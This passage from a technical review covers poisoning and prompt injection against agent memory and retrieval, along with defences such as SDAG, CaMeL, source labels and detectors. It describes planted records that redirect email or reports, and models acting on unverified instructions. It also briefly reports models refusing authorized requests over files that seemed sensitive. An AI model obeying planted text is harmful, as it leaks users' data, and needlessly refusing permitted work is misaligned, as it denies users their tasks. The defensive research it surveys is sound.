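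| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.4% | 80.4% | 73.7% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 84.1% | 81.5% | 73.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1% | 80.1% | 75.2% |

A strong distractor lowered accuracy by between 5.9 and 11.5 percentage points across all seven models. Passages that mentioned a wrong answer, even with a disclaimer, were more distracting than passages that only discussed a related topic, which were among the least distracting. In one example, a passage described a film as a common but mistaken answer to the question, and a small model gave that film as its answer even though the right passage was also in the prompt. A handbook chunk on sick pay is therefore probably harmless next to one on parental leave, unless it also gives a number of weeks that the model could mistake for the length of the leave.

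Better search does not stop irrelevant passages from distracting the model. The irrelevant passages that ranked highest were the most distracting, and re-ranking the results with a second model made the top ones even more distracting.

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 11 sets of tasks, adding a random document, a random chat history or a distractor that a language model had written for the question. On the three sets that involve retrieval, a random document lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by between 0.5 and 3 points. The distractors lowered it by 1.6 points on one set and by about 50 on each of the other two.

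The paper's headline drop of up to 80% is a relative fall in one small model's harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down sharply. That model's ordinary average fell by 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8. Lee and colleagues also gave models tools such as a retriever and a calculator, which improved results on clean inputs but worsened them on noisy ones, partly because the agents relied too heavily on tool outputs.

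The newest models in that test date from 2025, and some later results are milder. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) added irrelevant rules to four-step logic puzzles. Most of the open models remained stable with 32 extra rules, and Qwen3.5 9B still solved every puzzle with 128. DeepSeek-R1 14B's accuracy fell to 65% with 64 extra rules. An irrelevant rule may be easier to ignore than a passage that suggests a rival answer, so these results do not show that newer models can ignore misleading neighbouring passages.

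### Records that are harmful only together or later

Deliberately planted text can be harder to recognise than a distractor. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, built 1,227 test cases in which an attacker's text enters an agent's memory through a user's message, a tool result or another agent. They distinguish three levels:

- **Single-record corruption.** One record is harmful by itself, such as a false statement that a company's software service has moved to an address the attacker controls.
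- **Compositional corruption.** The attacker spreads the claim over several records. One mentions that there are two environments for deploying software, another that the new one is faster, and a third gives its address. The harm appears when the agent retrieves them together.
- **Context-triggered corruption.** A record has no effect until a particular task comes up, such as a rule to copy an outside address on the month-end financial report.

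The table shows how often the agents' later behaviour matched the attacker's goal, averaged over ten models:

| Defence | Single record | Several records | Triggered later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Consistency check before storage | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Language model judging each record before storage | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Giving less weight to unreliable sources at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
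| Combined defence | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

Newer models were not safer. With no defence, the overall rate was 66.9% for GPT-5 and 54.7% for GPT-4o.

Gao and colleagues conclude that checks before storage have a structural blind spot for the second and third levels. Their results support this more clearly for records that work together. The language model judge cut triggered attacks by about 75%, close to the 73% for single-record attacks, but it cut attacks spread over several records by only 57%. This makes sense, because the rule about the financial report already names an outside recipient when the agent stores it, whereas the remark about two environments reveals nothing suspicious at that point.

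To test whether records depended on each other, the researchers removed them from the retrieved set and measured how much the response changed. If Δᵢ is the change from removing record *i*, and Δᵢⱼ the change from removing both *i* and *j*, the interaction is

Ω = Δᵢ + Δⱼ − Δᵢⱼ.

If an attack needs both records, removing either or both stops it, so all three changes equal 1 and Ω = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If each record independently contributed half of the effect, Ω would be 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. The measured average Ω was 0.176. Removing all planted fragments turned 88.9% of corrupted responses back into clean ones.

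The need to retrieve every fragment also limits these attacks. With defences applied before storage, 38.6% of the attacks spread over several records entered memory but were never retrieved as a complete set. Of those that were retrieved in full, 83.6% changed the agent's behaviour. Giving less weight to unreliable sources probably works well here because losing one fragment can break the attack. Expansion could make the attacks more likely to succeed, since a link or a shared episode can bring in fragments that the search alone would have missed.

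### Why prompt-injection detectors miss planted facts

Many existing defences scan text for instructions to the model. Dash and colleagues used MPBench, their collection of attacks and harmless examples, to test whether four of these defences could also detect attempts to poison memory.

| Defence | Attacks detected | Harmless text flagged | Explicit attacks detected | Attacks resembling ordinary content detected |
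|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.3% | 0.3% | 51.7% | 18.3% |
| DataFilter | 23.0% | 53.3% | 28.9% | 10.7% |
| CommandSans | 52.3% | 45.0% | 68.3% | 28.3% |
| PromptArmor | 67.7% | 1.0% | 84.4% | 42.5% |

PromptArmor, which uses a large language model as its detector, did best but still missed more than half of the attacks that looked like ordinary facts or records of past work. Although its false-alarm rate is low, only about 41% of its alarms would be correct if attacks were as rare as 1% of incoming texts.

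Adapting the detectors to memory poisoning helped little. Retraining PIGuard raised its detection rate for attacks resembling ordinary content to 46.7%, but its false alarm rate rose to 5.3% and it caught slightly fewer explicit attacks. Adapting PromptArmor lowered its overall detection rate to 61.6%. A false statement of company policy can look just like a true one, so a detector needs information about who wrote the statement or whether it is accurate.

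### Arrival and influence

Planted text that reaches the model does not always change the model's behavior. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) separately measured whether an agent stored a fabricated memory about its user after reading a hostile document, whether the system retrieved that memory in a later session, and whether the model then used it.

For the later stages, they put 400 fabricated memories into a store alongside ordinary ones. Half were meant to influence conversation and half to influence actions. Half of the later requests were related to the planted memory and half were not. A separate model chose which memories to retrieve. The table gives the range across six assistant models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro:

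| Planted memory and later request | Retrieved | Used once retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| Actions, related request | 94–98% | 60–89% |
| Actions, unrelated request | 13–18% | 6–17% |
| Conversation, related request | 90–95% | 42–85% |
| Conversation, unrelated request | 3–8% | 0–6% |

Models differ widely in how often they use planted text once it is retrieved. For related conversations, the system retrieved the planted memory 94% of the time for GPT-5.4 and 95% for DeepSeek V4-Pro, but GPT-5.4 used it in 42% of cases and DeepSeek in 85%. *MemoryDojo* also found a gap between retrieval and use with Letta, which returned the planted text to one model in every later task, although the agent seldom acted on it.

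Low storage rates can mislead in the same way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 6.5% of the memories aimed at actions when it controlled its own memory, yet it used 60% of those retrieved for a related request. Its main protection was refusing to store them, which would not have helped if another component had stored the text.

For related action requests, Pulipaka and colleagues estimate that the complete attack succeeded between 3% and 66% of the time, depending on the model. A test of expansion should therefore measure how often hostile text enters the context separately from how often it changes an answer or action. Filters and permission checks reduce how often the text gets in, while safeguards inside the context aim to reduce how often it has an effect.

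### Stopping attention between documents

One such safeguard changes how the model reads. Attention normally lets each token draw on every earlier token, so the model's internal representation of a genuine document can depend on a planted one that came before it. Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026), in *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, block this with a method called SDAG. A token may draw on an earlier token only if at least one of these conditions holds:

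- the earlier token is in the task instructions;
- both tokens are in the same retrieved document;
- the later token is in the question or the answer.

The model therefore processes each document separately but can still use all of them when it writes the answer. The method needs no extra model calls or retraining.

In the main tests, one of the retrieved documents argued for a false answer. These are the results for Llama 8B with five documents:

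| Questions | Correct, normal attention | Correct, SDAG | Attacker's answer, normal attention | Attacker's answer, SDAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 15% | 23% | 68% | 41% |
| TriviaQA | 54% | 69% | 47% | 20% |
| Natural Questions | 33% | 37% | 41% | 17% |

The attacker's answer became much less common, but some of the questions that had received it now got a different wrong answer. With two planted documents out of five, SDAG still gave the attacker's answer to 63% of the HotpotQA questions. The rate was 32% with RAGDefender alone, the filter that clusters retrieved documents, and 28% with both defenses.

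Dekel and colleagues also tested whether planted text affected how the model represented genuine documents. They processed a set of documents together, then let the model answer from its representation of a single genuine document. The model's average probability of starting the correct answer was 0.049 with normal attention and 0.060 with SDAG. The difference was statistically significant but small, so it may explain only part of SDAG's benefit.

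SDAG reduced accuracy when an answer needed more than one document. Dekel and colleagues tested such questions with only the right documents supplied and no attack. Accuracy fell from 78% to 71% for Llama, from 78% to 75% for Qwen and from 79% to 73% for Mistral. After brief training with SDAG on 1,000 similar questions, the models scored 92%, 79% and 80%. The researchers take this to mean that training fully recovers the loss. However, they compared the trained models with untrained ones using normal attention, so the improvement may partly reflect practice on the same kind of question.

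An operator also needs to control the model's attention, which the providers of most commercial models do not allow. Most tests used models with seven or eight billion parameters, although the method also helped a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

SDAG's protection depends on what counts as one document. It can separate a planted paragraph from the matching text if the paragraph is in its own linked note, but the two can still interact if they are in the same parent passage or episode. A system could split the passage into smaller blocks, but the model would then lose some of the context that expansion was meant to supply.

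### Answering from each passage separately

A stricter form of isolation gives each passage to the model in a separate call. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) propose this in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. The system takes three steps:

1. It divides the retrieved passages into separate groups, which may contain one passage each.
2. The model answers the question from each group without seeing the others.
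3. The system combines the answers, for instance by keeping the keywords that appear in enough of them.

A planted passage can then corrupt only the answer from its own group. For some questions, the method can prove that a limited number of planted passages could not change the result, whatever they contained.

The simplest way to combine the answers is a vote. If *a* passages support the correct answer and *m* planted passages support the same false one, the correct answer wins when

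a > m,

provided that the other passages produce no answer or different ones. Two genuine passages outvote one planted passage. But if only one genuine passage contains the answer, a single planted passage can force a tie. Voting is also useless when planted documents fill every place in the results, as Chen and colleagues' planted clusters sometimes did.

Retrieving surrounding context makes votes harder to count, because a hostile document may return as several chunks, or an episode may return alongside a fact taken from it. If each item gets a vote, one writer can look like several independent sources. The system needs to know where each item came from so that it can count items from the same source as one.

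Separate answering can also undo the benefit of expansion. In the parental leave example, a model that reads only the first chunk answers sixteen weeks without the probation rule, and a model that reads only the second cannot give a number. Voting between these answers cannot produce the correct, qualified one. Putting the chunks in one group solves this, but it lets a hostile neighbour in that group affect the answer again. Each group also needs its own model call, so compute rises with the number of groups.

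### Source labels and warnings

Another approach keeps all the text together and tells the model where each part came from. *SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) begins by examining four related agent systems, including OpenClaw. None gave the model a stable user identifier or a list of what the user was allowed to do.

The researchers then tested ten models on 135 pairs of requests. In some pairs, a user asks the agent to complete the tasks in a memo. The memo's text is the same in both versions, but a header names either a verified colleague or an unverified outsider as the author. The model should complete the colleague's tasks and refuse the outsider's. Other pairs vary what the user is allowed to do. A model passes a pair only if it gets both halves right, so a model that always refuses scores zero.

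| What the system provides | Unauthorized requests refused | Authorized requests completed | Both halves right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels or permissions | 40% | 61.0% | 5.8% |
| Source labels and the user's permissions | 86% | 62.9% | 49.3% |
| The same, plus a perfect block on unauthorized actions | 100% | 62.9% | 62.9% |

For pairs that depended on a document's author, source labels alone raised the share in which models handled both halves correctly from 6.2% to 49.6%. With these labels, models completed 58.0% of the authorized requests and refused 91.2% of the unauthorized ones, which means they still obeyed about one in eleven instructions from an unverified source. Models also followed a forged header or permission inside a document in 25 of 300 runs, although six of the ten models never did.

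Models also failed on more than a third of authorized requests, with or without labels. Sometimes they refused because a file seemed sensitive, even though the user had permission to use it. Making models more suspicious could add to these failures.

Pulipaka and colleagues placed markers around outside text and warned the model not to form memories from it. For memories meant to influence conversation, this cut the share that GPT-5.5 stored from 99.8% to 4.6%. The same warning reduced GPT-5.4's rate only from 99.4% to 69.6%, and an attack adapted to the defence raised it to 84.0%. Another prompt, refined automatically, cut Kimi K2.6's rate from 95.0% to 6.2%, but an adapted attack brought it back to 64.6%. The tests measured only whether models stored the memories, not whether a warning stops a model from using a planted memory after retrieval.

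The system should label each item in expanded text rather than the result as a whole. If a single header named a trusted colleague as the author of an issue, it would also appear to cover strangers' comments below it. An episode that contains both the user's words and a web page has the same problem.

### A planner that never reads untrusted text

Labels leave the decision to a model that has already read the hostile text. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, which introduces a system called CaMeL. It separates planning from reading:

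1. A planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. It never sees the text that those tools return.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches the documents or messages it needs.
3. When the program needs information from untrusted text, such as a date in an email, a second model reads the text and returns the value. This model cannot call tools.
4. The software records where each value came from and who may see it, and checks these records against a security policy before each tool call.

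The *ZoneClaw* test planted a claim that all outgoing mail goes to an outside address for audit purposes. If a user asks CaMeL to email a colleague, the planner writes a program with one recipient, and the planted claim cannot lead it to add a second because the planner never receives that claim. This protection disappears if the developer loads the agent's memory into the planner's prompt, as Hermes loads memory into the prompt of its single model. The system has to treat memory as untrusted text unless it can establish where each entry came from.

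On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel and banking tasks with prompt-injection attacks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Part of the gap arises because CaMeL fixes its plan in advance. It cannot easily follow a request to complete whatever tasks a memo contains, because the planner would have to read the memo to know which tools to use. Some of the legitimate requests in Siu and colleagues' tests take this form.

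### Tracking untrusted data to the tool call

A fixed plan does not protect the data that passes through it. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to the address in yesterday's meeting notes. The plan is legitimate, but a planted line in the notes can change the address. The system has to track that the address came from untrusted text, and either block the email or ask the user to confirm.

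Information-flow tracking does this by making every computed value inherit its inputs' labels, much as a stored summary does under strict inheritance. If the software computes a value *y* from several inputs *x*, the sources of *y* are

L(y) = ⋃ L(x).

A policy for email might require the recipient's address to come only from trusted sources, while allowing untrusted text in the body. Another might require every recipient to have permission to see every source used in the body. The system enforces these rules in ordinary code, so persuasive wording in a document cannot change them.

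Tracking becomes imprecise when a single model reads everything. Any word in its output could depend on any item in the context, so a cautious system has to label the output with the sources of everything in *C*. One untrusted neighbour then makes every later action suspect. If each item has an independent 5% chance of being untrusted, adding ten neighbours to a single item raises the chance that the output is labelled untrusted from 5% to 43%. CaMeL reduces the problem by giving the reading model only the text it needs for each value.

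Siu and colleagues' perfect block sets an upper limit on what such controls could achieve in their tests. It stopped every unauthorized action, but the models still got both halves right in only 62.9% of pairs, because a block cannot complete an authorized action that the model never attempts. Tracking systems such as CaMeL can approach this limit, but the researchers did not test one.

Controls on actions are the strongest protection in this group for an agent that can send money, delete files or email outsiders, because they don't depend on the model recognising an attack. They do much less for an agent that only answers questions. If a planted handbook chunk changes sixteen weeks of leave to twenty-six, the agent can give the employee the false number without breaking any rule about recipients or tools.

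Isolation can help if other passages give the correct number, and a source label can help if the chunk came from an unusual place. Neither can reliably correct a false chunk in the company's own handbook when no other source contradicts it. An operator who wants to combine neighbouring passages still has to check their accuracy before the model reads them.
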